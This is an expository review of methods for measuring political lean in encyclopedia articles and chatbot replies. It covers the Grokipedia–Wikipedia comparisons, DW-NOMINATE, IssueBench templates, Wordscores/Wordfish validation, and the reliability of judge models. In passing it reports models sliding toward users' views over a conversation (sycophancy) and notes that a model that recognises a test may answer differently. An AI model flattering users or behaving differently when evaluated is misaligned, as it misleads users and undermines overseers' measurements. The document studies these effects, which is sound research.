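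Political DEBATE, an entailment classifier for political texts, scored every sentence of at least five words. For each sentence, it estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. The shift for each pair of articles is the Grokipedia article's lean minus the Wikipedia article's.

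For example, both encyclopedias report that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence introduces him as "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives was 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. Over the whole biography, the lean was 0.056 for Wikipedia and 0.182 for Grokipedia.

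DeWine's shift of 0.126 equals the Republican average in February. Grokipedia's version was further right for 89% of the 572 Republicans and 53% of the 590 Democrats. The average shift among Democrats was 0.001, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

In Grokipedia's biographies of Democrats, the probability of supporting conservatives rose by 0.044 and the probability of supporting liberals rose by 0.043, so the two increases nearly cancelled out in the average. These biographies thus contain more sentences that sound partisan, in both directions. In the biographies of Republicans, the probability of supporting conservatives rose by 0.129, while the probability of supporting liberals rose by only 0.002.

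Koch and Posztos also ran the classifier on 98,013 pairs of biographies covering well-known people of all kinds. The average shift was only 0.002, so Grokipedia's house style alone doesn't make the classifier rate a text as more conservative.

A phrase count gave a similar result for Republicans. Phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's ($p < 10^{-14}$). Democratic biographies showed no detectable increase. The count is useful confirmation because it doesn't share the classifier's training, but like the classifier, it can't distinguish describing a politician's views from supporting them.

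Grokipedia appears to have been partly rewritten in March, but the pattern was nearly the same in November. Among the politicians in the first sample, the average shift was 0.125 for Republicans and 0.000 for Democrats.

### DW-NOMINATE and the stretched spectrum

Party membership is a crude measure, so Koch and Posztos also used DW-NOMINATE scores, which place members of Congress according to their votes. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began developing the NOMINATE family of methods in the early 1980s. Aldahoul and colleagues used a closely related method, W-NOMINATE, to place language models on the same map as legislators.

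The method assumes that each vote offers two outcomes, each with its own place on the scale, and that members tend to vote for the nearer one. In one dimension, the chance that member $i$ votes yes on bill $j$ is

$$P(\text{yes}_{ij}) = \Phi\big(\beta\,[u(x_i - y_j) - u(x_i - n_j)]\big), \qquad u(d) = e^{-w^2d^2/2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the member's position, $y_j$ is the position of the outcome if the bill passes, and $n_j$ is its position if the bill fails. The function $u$ is highest when an outcome matches the member's position and decreases with distance. $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability, and $\beta$ and $w$ are constants that the method estimates along with the positions.

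DW stands for "dynamic, weighted". The method analyses many Congresses together and uses members who serve in several of them to link the scale across time. The full version has two dimensions. The first corresponds to left and right and runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to +1 for the most conservative. Only people who have voted in Congress have scores, which left 1,022 of the 1,614 politicians.

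In November, lean rose with DW-NOMINATE in both encyclopedias, by 0.210 per unit on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia. Grokipedia's slope was therefore 2.08 times as steep, with a confidence interval from 1.99 to 2.17. Random error in the DW-NOMINATE scores would flatten both slopes by the same factor, leaving this ratio unchanged. The ratio was 2.02 among current members of Congress. It stayed between 1.94 and 2.33 within each party, in the February data alone, and in the third of pairs whose articles were closest in length.

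The fitted shift for a politician at position $x$ is

$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227x$$

Democrats do not move on average because the point of zero shift, about −0.3, falls among them. A very liberal member at −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left, and a conservative at +0.6 moves 0.20 to the right.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. The stretching is clear, but the formula also shifts a politician at zero to the right by 0.067. An even stretch around zero would have moved typical Democrats to the left about as far as it moved typical Republicans to the right. "Stretched and shifted to the right" would describe the result better, though zero on DW-NOMINATE isn't proven to be neutral.

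They also tested whether Grokipedia favours politicians whom xAI's owner, Elon Musk, supported. The shift averaged 0.172 for 27 Republicans in races where Musk's America PAC had spent at least $100,000, and 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparably contested races without its money. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.072. A large bonus for Musk's candidates is therefore unlikely, but a modest one could go undetected in so small a sample.

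### The same subject can still mean different contents

Pairing two articles on one politician fixes the subject, but the articles can still differ in what they include. Suppose that sentences about a conservative's policy views score 0.8 on average and all other sentences score 0. If 20 of the 100 sentences in Wikipedia's article and 40 of the 100 in Grokipedia's are about those views, the articles' average leans are 0.16 and 0.32, even though both describe the views in identical terms.

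A difference like this across all politicians would double the slope even if the framing were the same. Matching articles by length would not remove it, because the two articles in the example are equally long. The rise in both probabilities for Democrats is also consistent with an encyclopedia that contains more text about politics.

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish describing a position from taking sides, and that only sentence-by-sentence labelling could do so. The DeWine example shows that framing plays some part, since both sentences report the same event. A natural next step would be to match many such sentences and measure the shift in those alone. Using a regression, Vlahos and colleagues found Grokipedia more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. This is a helpful complement because it measures how favourable an article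 is, not how conservative its author sounds.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay usually covers only the first reply. The user's second message responds to what the original model wrote, so sending it to another model would produce a conversation that makes little sense.

A model's later replies can differ much from its first. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 289 five-turn conversations in which simulated users pressed their own view. In 44% of them, the model's first reply did not match the user's position but its last reply did. The models typically began with a balanced answer and moved towards the user's side. Real users are probably less persistent, but the first reply may be the most neutral in a conversation.

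Replayed prompts also lack memory and personal instructions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) asked ChatGPT eight questions with no profile and with Republican and Democratic profiles, supplied through either memory or custom instructions. One of its measures was the share of the distinct words in two replies that appeared in both. This averaged 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic replies that used memory and 0.23 between the two sets of Republican replies, so replies for opposite parties overlapped about as much as replies for the same party. Word overlap is too crude to show whether a profile changed the politics of a reply. A judge model could compare the replies' positions, but the researcher would also need repeated replies with the same profile to see how much positions vary when the profile stays the same.

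Most replays go through a company's programming interface, which leaves out the product's system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see). *Templated or fully synthetic?* lists other missing parts, including safety classifiers, location detection and web search, and predicts that they would change the responses.

A few hidden sentences in a system prompt can change a conversation's politics while the model stays the same. In the persuasion experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, conversations ended on the model's assigned side 60% of the time when a system prompt gently told the model to argue for it, and 50% of the time without that instruction. No company is likely to give a general chatbot such an instruction.

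Finally, a replay gives every model prompts from WildChat's users instead of from its own. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, a 2026 study, simulated users with five political orientations argued over 62 propositions in 44,640 conversations. Models adopted the user's position at significantly different rates for left-leaning and right-leaning users. A replay therefore removes any difference in position that comes from each chatbot's audience.

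### Building prompts from templates

Real prompts are spread unevenly over issues, and many issues come up too rarely to support an estimate. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *IssueBench* by recombining parts of real prompts. They began with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. From the political messages, they extracted 212 issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about [issue]". They kept the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every template with every wording of each issue gives 2,490,576 prompts.

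Every issue goes into the same templates, so differences between issues can't arise from users requesting more essays on one and more song lyrics on another. Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models, and a judge model placed each response on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against. With neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 of the 212 issues, which was neutral or ambivalent on 69 and for or against on 111. Some of those 111 stances were uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but the model also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree.

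The wording made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour of 167 issues when the prompt called them good and against 197 when it called them bad. The neutral wording is the natural choice for measuring a default position, provided it really is neutral.

Röttger and colleagues also found the models strikingly similar. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between any two was at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure stays small even for differences that matter. In the replay by Aldahoul and colleagues, the net leans of Mistral Large 3 and the original GPT replies differ by 17 points, yet the divergence between their overall label splits is only about 0.03.

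On 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered the same questions on iSideWith. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of them. On a scale from −1 to +1, their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The voters were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

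### Two neutral prompts, two positions

*Templated or fully synthetic?* tested whether neutral templates are as neutral as they look. It covered six topics and three tasks: writing, seeking information and asking for an opinion. For each topic and task, it used 50 neutral prompts made from templates and 50 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing examples of real prompts. It sent both sets to GPT 5.4 mini, and the same three judges scored the responses from −2 to +2. The table gives the average scores for neutral prompts on the two topics where the methods differed most. Negative scores favour urgent climate action in the first three rows, and positive scores favour Ukraine in the last three.

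| Topic and task | Templates | Prompts written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Climate change, opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Climate change, writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine, information | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine, opinion | +1.16 | +0.26 |
| Russia and Ukraine, writing | +1.36 | +0.02 |

GPT 5.4 mini appears to take strong positions on both topics in the first column but to lean only slightly in the second. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task, responses to the neutral templates were on average 0.48 points from the middle of the scale, compared with 0.07 for responses to the other prompts.

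The study traces the gap to the phrases that fill the templates. One is "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which the model apparently treated as implying that the invasion was unjustified. Each phrase has to name the topic and fit grammatically into every template, including the positive and negative versions, and few phrases that do so are free of slant. The two methods hardly differed on artificial intelligence, where the phrases caused less trouble, so templates are not always misleading. Researchers can check for the problem by asking people to guess which side a supposedly neutral prompt favours.

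The prompts that Claude wrote also looked more natural than the templates. Three people ranked prompts by how likely a person was to have typed them. Real prompts had an average rank of 1.25 and Claude's had 1.26, while templates came last at 1.53. The language models in the same test picked out the templates even more consistently. A model that recognises a test may answer it differently, but the study did not examine whether GPT 5.4 mini did so.

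A prompt that looks natural may not draw the same response as a real one. The study could not check this directly, because only 7 of its 54 combinations of topic, task and user stance had more than 50 real prompts. Its logs held four prompts on the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, which mostly took place after users had written the other prompts. Replaying real prompts is still safer for topics that the logs cover well. For newer or rarer topics, a researcher could build prompts in two different ways and treat a position as established only if it appears with both.

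## How well the estimates agree with independent measures

Researchers have to compare an estimate with an independent measure to find out whether it captures a political position. Political scientists have made such comparisons for parties and legislators for more than twenty years. Estimates for chatbots are harder to check because chatbots have no voting record and experts have not agreed on where to place them.

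### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence that text-based estimates are valid is agreement with an independent measure. If one party is to the left of another according to experts, voters or roll-call votes, estimates from the parties' texts should place them in the same order. Methodologists call this agreement convergent or criterion validity.

Estimates from different methods also support each other when they agree, as long as the methods don't make the same errors. For example, a phrase count and a judge model might both place a chatbot on the left.

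Researchers can also test whether a method recovers a known difference, for example between parties in different parliamentary groups, or between a model they trained on conservative text and one they trained on liberal text. Such tests are part of what methodologists call construct or predictive validity.

Finally, an estimate should stay stable when a researcher changes something with no political meaning, such as whether to delete punctuation. Stability alone proves little, because a method can produce the same error every time.

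### Word counts on 254 manifestos

In *Computers, coders, and voters*, Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues (2015) ran Wordscores and Wordfish on the same 254 party manifestos from 33 elections, 24 in Denmark and 9 in Germany. They compared the results with experts' rankings of the parties, the Comparative Manifesto Project's hand coding of the manifestos, and the average left-right position that each party's voters gave themselves.

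They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ parties without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a party's two ranks. With five parties, swapping one pair of neighbours gives 0.9 and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.8. A random order reaches 0.8 or more about 7% of the time, so a high figure from one election means little. An average of 0.8 over many elections is hard to get by luck. The table shows the averages.

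| Country and method | Experts | Hand coding | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Wordscores | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Germany, Wordfish | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Denmark, Wordscores | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Denmark, Wordfish | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Wordfish did well in Germany and failed in Denmark, even though Hjorth and colleagues chose whichever direction of its scale gave the higher average correlation. The Danish manifestos averaged about 1,200 words, compared with 10,300 for the German ones. When the researchers cut the German manifestos to Danish length by randomly sampling words, roughly half of the German advantage disappeared. They attributed the rest to more ideologically charged language in Germany. This is plausible, but the Danish data also cover more parties and a much longer period.

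This result suggests that Wordfish would work poorly on chatbot replies. A thousand pooled replies are easily as long as a German manifesto, but pooling doesn't make their vocabulary more partisan.

### A stricter test of Wordscores

A rank correlation ignores distances. Bruinsma and Gemenis (2019), in *Validating Wordscores*, consider it far too lenient for a method that claims to measure how far apart parties are. They used the concordance correlation coefficient instead:

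$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation, the $s$ terms are the two measures' standard deviations, and the bar terms are their means. Suppose that experts' placements of parties have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a method preserves the parties' relative positions but halves the distances between them and shifts their mean 2 points to the right. The ordinary and rank correlations are both 1, but the concordance is 4/9, or about 0.44.

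Bruinsma and Gemenis used Wordscores, with manifestos for the 2004 European elections as reference texts, to estimate the positions of 117 parties from 23 countries in 2009. On the left-right scale, the concordance between Wordscores and the other measures ranged from 0.2 to 0.55, depending on the source of the reference scores. The other measures were an expert survey and two sets of judgements by people who had read party documents, and their concordance with one another ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. This comparison is the most useful part of the design because it allows Wordscores to be judged by the level of agreement other measures achieve rather than by an arbitrary idea of a "good" correlation.

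The strictness of the statistic explains only part of the low agreement. On the left-right scale, ordinary correlations were similar or slightly higher, but they were always lower than the correlations among the other measures.

In a second test, Bruinsma and Gemenis used each measure to predict which political group a party joined in the European Parliament. Agreement between predicted and actual groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at best 0.20 with Wordscores and 0.77 with the expert survey. The experts may have had the groups in mind when they placed the parties. But individual students who read the manifestos and gave an overall judgement reached 0.44, so the documents contained information that Wordscores missed.

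The documents were uneven and included short pamphlets and texts that describe other parties' positions. Bruinsma and Gemenis kept these because researchers tend to use such collections as they find them, and a chatbot corpus would be even messier.

### How the same evidence can look like success or failure

Klemmensen, Hobolt and Hansen had earlier concluded from Danish manifestos and government speeches that Wordscores estimates are largely similar to independent measures (*Estimating policy positions using political texts*, 2007). Bruinsma and Gemenis interpreted the same correlations as a failure, because Wordscores agreed with the expert surveys less well than the Manifesto Project's hand coding did, and defenders of Wordscores had criticised that hand coding for agreeing poorly with experts. Klemmensen, Hobolt and Hansen also all worked on the 2015 comparison, so the two favourable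 results are not fully independent.

Bruinsma and Gemenis also repeated the original British validation by Laver and colleagues and found that adding or removing manifestos could change how well Wordscores matched the experts. This can happen because the original rescaling stretches each text's score according to the spread of the whole batch. A company that validated a chatbot scale this way could improve the result by choosing which competitors to include.

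Nobody can observe a party's true position, so no benchmark gives it. Lowe and Benoit (2013) used human judgement as the benchmark for estimates from text. When people read the same texts that the method scores, a gap between what politicians say and how they vote can't explain a disagreement between the readers and the method, but the readers' errors or disagreements among themselves still can.

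### Language models against readers and votes

On human texts, judge models have agreed with independent measures better than word counts have. Le Mens and Gallego report correlations above 0.90 between the best models' estimates and each type of benchmark: ratings by ordinary readers, coding by experts, and roll-call votes. For the votes, which are the most independent of these, they averaged the scores of 100 tweets from each of 98 senators and compared the averages with the senators' voting records. They also estimated the positions of 18 British manifestos and 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate in ten languages.

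Readers' ratings contain noise, which lowers even a perfect method's correlation with them. If a benchmark's reliability is $R$ (roughly, the correlation between the average ratings of two similar groups of readers), dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R}$ estimates what it would be without that noise. Le Mens and Gallego give reliabilities of 0.80 for Democrats' tweets and 0.87 for Republicans'. With this correction, GPT-4o's correlation rises from 0.68 to about 0.76 among Democrats and from 0.66 to about 0.71 among Republicans. Noise in the ratings therefore explains less than half of the drop from the overall correlation of 0.92.

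The best models' scores for single tweets were about as accurate as the average of four or more readers. Accuracy varied by language for some models, and Le Mens and Gallego warn that such differences can bias later comparisons. A study of chatbots in several languages would need to check accuracy separately in each one.

### Preparing the text

Before counting words, researchers usually decide whether to keep punctuation, numbers, capital letters, very common words, rare words and word endings, and whether to also count phrases. These seven yes-or-no decisions give 128 possible versions of the same corpus. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, showed that the decisions have "profound effects" on results from methods that, like Wordfish, learn a scale without reference texts. They argue that political theory is usually too vague to settle the choice,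 and they offer software that shows how much the findings could vary with it.

According to Nanni, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics*, Denny and Spirling found Wordfish very sensitive even to the removal of punctuation or common words, neither of which should alter a text's political message. Cutting off word endings can also cause errors, since a crude rule may turn "party" into "part". Reducing words to their dictionary forms is gentler, and Nanni and colleagues found that it made little difference to how well the estimates agreed with experts.

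Some choices matter less for methods that use reference texts. Bruinsma and Gemenis got nearly identical Wordscores results when they deleted the 20 most frequent words instead of a standard list of common words, but the results were poor either way.

Researchers have to make choices about chatbot text that they don't face with manifestos, such as whether to keep the asterisks, headings, emoji and bullet points that many replies contain. If a new version of a chatbot uses more bullet points and the researcher keeps the symbols, Wordfish's main dimension could reflect formatting. The simplest precaution is to repeat the analysis with each reasonable way of preparing the corpus and report how often the models keep the same order. With judge models, the choice of prompt, filter for political replies and judge can also change the estimates, as Parschan's comparison showed.

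### Where the methods succeed

Word counts work best on manifestos for the same election, which cover roughly the same issues in the same style. They work much worse on speeches that mix topics. Hjorth and colleagues cite a failed attempt by Grimmer and Stewart to recover left-right positions from the US Congressional Record with Wordfish, a word-count method. Wordfish also did badly on the combined speeches of Irish legislators, until Lauderdale and Herzog analyzed each debate separately.

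Taking account of word meaning improves the estimates. Nanni and colleagues' method, which gives words with similar meanings similar representations, was better than Wordfish at placing parties on European integration from speeches in the European Parliament.

Judge models handle mixed text better, as the results for senators' tweets show. But senators nearly always argue for their own side, whereas much of what chatbots write is explanation. High correlations for senators therefore show that a judge can recognise partisan writing, but they are much weaker evidence that it can measure a slight lean in an answer about how a tax works.

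### Training a value into a model

Nobody knows an AI system's true position, but researchers can create a known difference by training a model to express a particular value, then check whether the method detects it. Rozado's left-tuned and right-tuned models provided this test for political position, and the phrase measure placed the right-tuned model only barely on the right.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained models to express each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy, justice and deception. They started with existing datasets that pair two responses to the same request. A labelling model, using the prompt from Anthropic's first study of values, listed the values in each response. For honesty, for example, the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed honesty and trained the model to prefer that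 response.

They did this with eight open models, then had each answer 6,360 prompts from IssueBench. These answers are elicited, although the prompts derive from real requests. The table shows how often the labeller found the intended value, averaged over the 15 values. "Instructed" means the system prompt included an instruction to express the value.

| Models | Neither | Instructed | Trained | Trained and instructed |
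|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.4–1.9% | 1.2–1.9% | 5.4–10.5% | 18.7–27.4% |
| Five models with chat training | 2.7–3.0% | 16.2–53.8% | 3.9–4.5% | 21.5–56.4% |

The labeller clearly detects a value when a chat model is instructed to express it. When chat models are trained to express the value but given no instructions, the detection rate rises only from about 3% to about 4%. Either the training hardly changed the responses or the labeller missed the change, and these rates don't distinguish between the two. Tests of this kind are informative when they succeed, but a failure could come from either the training or the measurement.

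A measure is more convincing if it rises with the strength of the training than if it only differs before and after. One setting controls how far training may move a model from its starting point. Among models that were both trained and instructed, the labeller found honesty in 59% of responses at the loosest setting, and in 25%, 19% and 16% as the setting tightened. Deception showed no such pattern and stayed between 6% and 9%.

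For each value, three people examined 100 of the responses that the labeller had picked for training. At least one of them found deception in 97% of the responses picked for deception, and violence in 99% of those picked for violence. The labeller was therefore good at choosing examples of both, which makes it more likely that the models didn't learn to express these values. The training sets for them were small, and earlier safety training may have interfered. This explanation remains uncertain because the check didn't measure how many deceptive responses the labeller overlooks.

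Empathy has the opposite problem. The labeller found it in 71% of responses from the empathy-trained models at the default setting, but people confirmed it in only 38% of the training responses they checked. Arora and colleagues suggest that people don't notice empathy when they expect it from any chatbot. If so, the labeller's rate may not measure how much empathy readers perceive.

The design is also partly circular, because the same labeller chose the training responses and scored the results. If it mistakes follow-up questions for curiosity, the model will learn to ask them and the labeller will count them as curiosity, so the test will succeed without measuring curiosity. This is a real possibility here, since the human annotators often confused curiosity with engagement. A different labeller, or people, should score the output.

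Training also changed more than the intended value. Models trained for creativity expressed innovation more often, and those trained for justice expressed fairness more often, as expected for nearly synonymous labels. But models trained for any of the 15 values also used more validating language, so a rise in warmth could result from training unrelated to warmth. A full test would specify in advance which values should stay the same as well as which should change.

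Even complete success wouldn't show that a method can detect the smaller differences found between commercial models. Instructions raised some rates from 3% to over 40%, whereas Anthropic's models differed by only a few tenths of a standard deviation on its axes.

### The same values as survey items and as advice

Another substitute for an outside benchmark is to measure the same value in two ways. Pourdavood put 55 World Values Survey items to Claude Sonnet 4 both as survey questions and as requests for advice, so all the answers were elicited rather than taken from ordinary use. If the survey answers predicted the positions implied by the advice, each format would support the other.

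The study doesn't report how well the two sets of positions correlate across the items, but anyone could calculate this from the responses Pourdavood has published. The result would need careful interpretation because, on many 10-point items, Claude gave the most extreme survey answer, while the judge that scored the advice never went above 9. The advice could therefore look more moderate than the survey answers only because of how the judge uses the scale.

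The style of the advice does suggest a real difference between Claude's survey answers and what it tells users. In the survey, Claude rated homosexuality and sex before marriage 10 out of 10 for justifiability in every run. When people asked for advice on moral questions, 76% of the responses set out several perspectives and leaned towards one, and only 13% gave a clear directive. Someone who saw only the survey answers would expect blunter advice.

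The survey answers were very stable. For 40 of the 47 items with repeated valid answers, Claude gave the same answer every time. Removing the system prompt raised refusals from 15% to 44% of responses, but the answers to the 33 items Claude answered under both conditions still correlated at 0.98. These results do not show that the survey answers predict what Claude writes in conversation.

On 31 of the 47 items, Claude's answers lay outside the range of national averages for all 90 countries. Pourdavood calls these positions that no human population holds, but an answer outside that range can still be common among individuals. For example, the highest national average for homosexuality was 9.02, which a country can reach only if a great many of its people answer 10, so Claude's answer on that item is quite ordinary for a person.

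### Stated values and values shown in dialogue

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values models stated with those they showed in dialogue. It used 4,941 situations in which someone wants guidance. For each, a model stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on ten broad values, such as security and benevolence. The model then wrote the advice, and a judge model labelled the same ten values in the reply. The situations were taken, partly paraphrased, from existing dialogue datasets, so the advice is elicited text too.

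The agreement scores are macro-F1, which is 1 for a perfect match. Four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 when they replied directly, and between 0.40 and 0.50 when they reasoned first. Random labels scored about 0.30.

These figures look worse than they are, because the measure treats a value that the reply never mentions as neutral. Suppose a model states that six values deserve encouragement, and its reply encourages three of them and leaves out the rest. It has contradicted nothing, but its F1 score for "encourage" is

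$$\frac{2 \times 3}{6 + 3} = 0.67$$

Short advice can't promote every value the adviser considers relevant. The study's distance measure shows milder disagreement. It was 0.17 for GPT-4o's direct replies, or about 3.4 steps across the ten values, where moving from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step and moving from "encourage" to "discourage" is two. Even if every difference were a complete reversal, there would be fewer than two per reply.

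The judge's errors further lower the measured agreement between stated and shown values. Its labels matched human ones at a kappa of about 0.62, while two people agreed with each other at 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 on the direction.

The random baseline is also easy to beat. A model that always endorses benevolence and always writes kindly would score above chance even if the situation had no effect on its output. Comparing each reply with the values the model stated for a different situation would show how much of the agreement is specific to the situation.

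Stated values are thus a poor benchmark for estimates from text. When the two disagree, the model's text may actually conflict with its stated values, or the measurement may be wrong. The disagreement between surveys and replayed prompts in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues could have either explanation.

### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

With no outside benchmark, many studies fall back on showing that several judge models agree. Suppose that each judge's score for a reply is the sum of three parts: the true position, an error that all the judges share, and an error of its own. If the parts are unrelated and have variances $T$, $S$ and $E$, then

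$$\text{agreement between judges} = \frac{T+S}{T+S+E}, \qquad \text{correlation with the truth} = \sqrt{\frac{T}{T+S+E}}$$

The shared error raises agreement and lowers accuracy. With $T = 1$, $S = 1$ and $E = 0.25$, the judges correlate with one another at 0.89 but with the truth at only 0.67. With no shared error, the same agreement would mean a correlation of 0.94 with the truth. The judges' scores alone don't show which case holds. Adding judges averages away each judge's own error, but in the first case even an unlimited panel would correlate with the truth at only 0.71.

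AI judges trained on much of the same text are likely to share errors, especially if they come from the same company. In Pourdavood's study, survey answers from Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku correlated at 0.96, so agreement between two such judges would add little evidence that their scores are right. A human checker may share the judge's errors too. One person checked 40 of the judge's scores for Claude's advice and agreed closely, but Pourdavood points out that the judge and the checker both had a Western perspective.

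Researchers can estimate the shared error if people have scored some of the same replies. They subtract the average human score from each judge's score and correlate what is left. For $K$ judges whose remaining errors correlate at $c$, the panel is worth

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)c}$$

independent judges. Four judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.4. Each reply needs many human ratings, because noise in the human average enters every judge's error and makes the judges look more alike than they are. An error that the human raters share with the judges will also cancel out in the subtraction and go unnoticed.

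### Validation on text from ordinary use

None of the three tests of AI values described above used replies written for real users. Studies that do use such replies have mostly checked whether labels are reasonable, as Huang and colleagues did with 80 conversations, or whether judges agree. Rozado compared estimates with an outside criterion, ratings of news outlets, but the text was written by journalists. None of these studies used replies from ordinary use to estimate the positions of whole models and then compared those estimates with independent placements, as is routine for manifestos.

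A politically mixed group of people could supply those placements by reading a random sample of each model's replies, together with the users' messages, without knowing which model wrote what. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* came fairly close to this. Thousands of people rated models' responses, but the researchers generated those responses for the study. The placements would also have to be reliable enough to distinguish one chatbot from another.

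A company or an outside researcher could also plant a known difference in real text. From 10,000 logged replies, they would randomly pick 500 that readers place at 0 and replace them with rewritten versions that readers place at +1. The average across all 10,000 should then rise by 0.05. If the method's estimate rises by only 0.02, the method understates this kind of difference by 60%. Repeating the test with replies rewritten to −1 would show whether the method responds equally to both sides. The planted replies should slant through their choice of facts as well as open advocacy.

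## Keeping one scale across model versions

An auditor who estimates a chatbot's position in January and its successor's in July can compare the two only if both estimates are on the same scale. Several of the methods described so far build a new scale each time someone runs them. Anchoring means fixing a scale so that positions estimated at different times are comparable.

### What refitting alone can do

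Suppose an auditor uses a method that, like Wordfish, scales the positions in every batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows three chatbots whose true positions are known. A and B stay the same, while C's maker replaces it with a version much further to the right.

| Chatbot | True position, January | True position, July | Fitted, January | Fitted, July | Apparent change |
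|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | −1.2 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | +2 | +8 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.2 |

A seems to have moved right and B left, although neither changed, and C's large move has almost disappeared. The new version of C shifted the batch's mean, which is the scale's zero, by 2. It also raised the standard deviation, which is the scale's unit, from 1.6 to 4.3. If July's fit had also come out mirrored, A would have jumped from −1.2 to +0.9.

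If two scales differ only in their zero point, unit or direction, a linear formula converts one into the other. No formula works if they measure different things, as when January's main dimension runs from political left to right and July's separates chatbots that use bullet points from those that don't. A quick check is to correlate the word or label weights from the two fits. A correlation near 1 or −1 suggests that the two dimensions are the same.

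### Wordscores: keep the reference texts

For Wordscores, the auditor calculates the word scores once and uses them, with Martin and Vanberg's rescaling, to place every later version. Political scientists also use fixed references across elections. A tutorial for the text-analysis software quanteda assigns expert-survey positions to German manifestos from 2013, then uses those manifestos as references to place the ones from 2017.

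This assumes that words keep their political meaning. Laver and colleagues concede that the assumption is unlikely to be entirely correct even between two consecutive elections, but argue that the previous election's manifestos are still the best context available.

The three-word example from earlier shows what happens when one side adopts a word the other side uses more. The left reference text used "workers" 8 times in 100 words and the right one twice, and a chatbot that used it 6 times was placed at −0.33. Suppose right-wing politicians start using "workers" as often as the left does, and the chatbot's next version follows the trend and uses it 8 times. With the old word scores, the new version is placed at −0.67. With a new right-wing reference text that reflects the change, it stays at −0.33.

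It is better to score both versions' replies twice, once with the old reference texts and once with new ones, than to replace the references at every audit, which would again give each audit its own scale. If the gap between the versions is similar both times, changes in vocabulary probably didn't cause it.

New issues are harder to handle because their vocabulary isn't in the reference texts. A reply about a recent issue gets its position only from the ordinary words around that vocabulary. Auditors should report the share of words that had a score, and treat a sharp fall in that share as a sign that the reference texts are out of date.

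### Wordfish: share the word weights

Slapin and Proksch made Wordfish suitable for time series by fitting the manifestos from several elections together, with one weight per word for the whole period. An auditor can pool the replies of successive chatbot versions in the same way, but adding a new version then changes the estimated positions of all the earlier ones. Alternatively, the auditor can use projection, keeping the word quantities from the first fit and estimating only the text quantities for the new replies. This leaves the earlier positions unchanged but ignores words that first appear in the new replies.

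Both approaches can fail if vocabulary differs more between dates than between political positions. The online tutorial *Wordfish* applied the method to US presidents' addresses and placed William Howard Taft's from 1909 and Donald Trump's from 2017 at opposite ends of the scale. If the scale's direction is set so that Ronald Reagan is to the right of Lyndon Johnson, Trump's address is the most left-wing. The scale probably reflects a century of change in how presidents speak.

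Researchers who study parties can drop words whose use differs more between years than between parties. In an audit of one chatbot, the date and the version change together, so dropping such words would also remove evidence of real drift. The auditor needs replies from other chatbots at the same dates to distinguish that drift from changes in language over time.

### Value axes: project or refit

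To project a new model onto an old value axis, the auditor scores the labels of the model's replies with the weights, label averages and standard deviation from the old fit. If the original study adjusted the labels for task, topic and user values, the auditor must reuse that adjustment too, or the axis's zero point will move.

Projection misses any trait that the old axis gives no weight. In the toy example with eight conversations, "brevity" had a weight of zero, so a new version could become much briefer without moving on that axis. To check for this, the auditor can calculate how much of the new model's variation the old axes capture. Anthropic's four axes captured 15% of the variation among the models used to build them. If they capture far less of a later model's variation, the auditor should refit the axes on pooled data, recalculate every model's position and publish both the old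 and new series.

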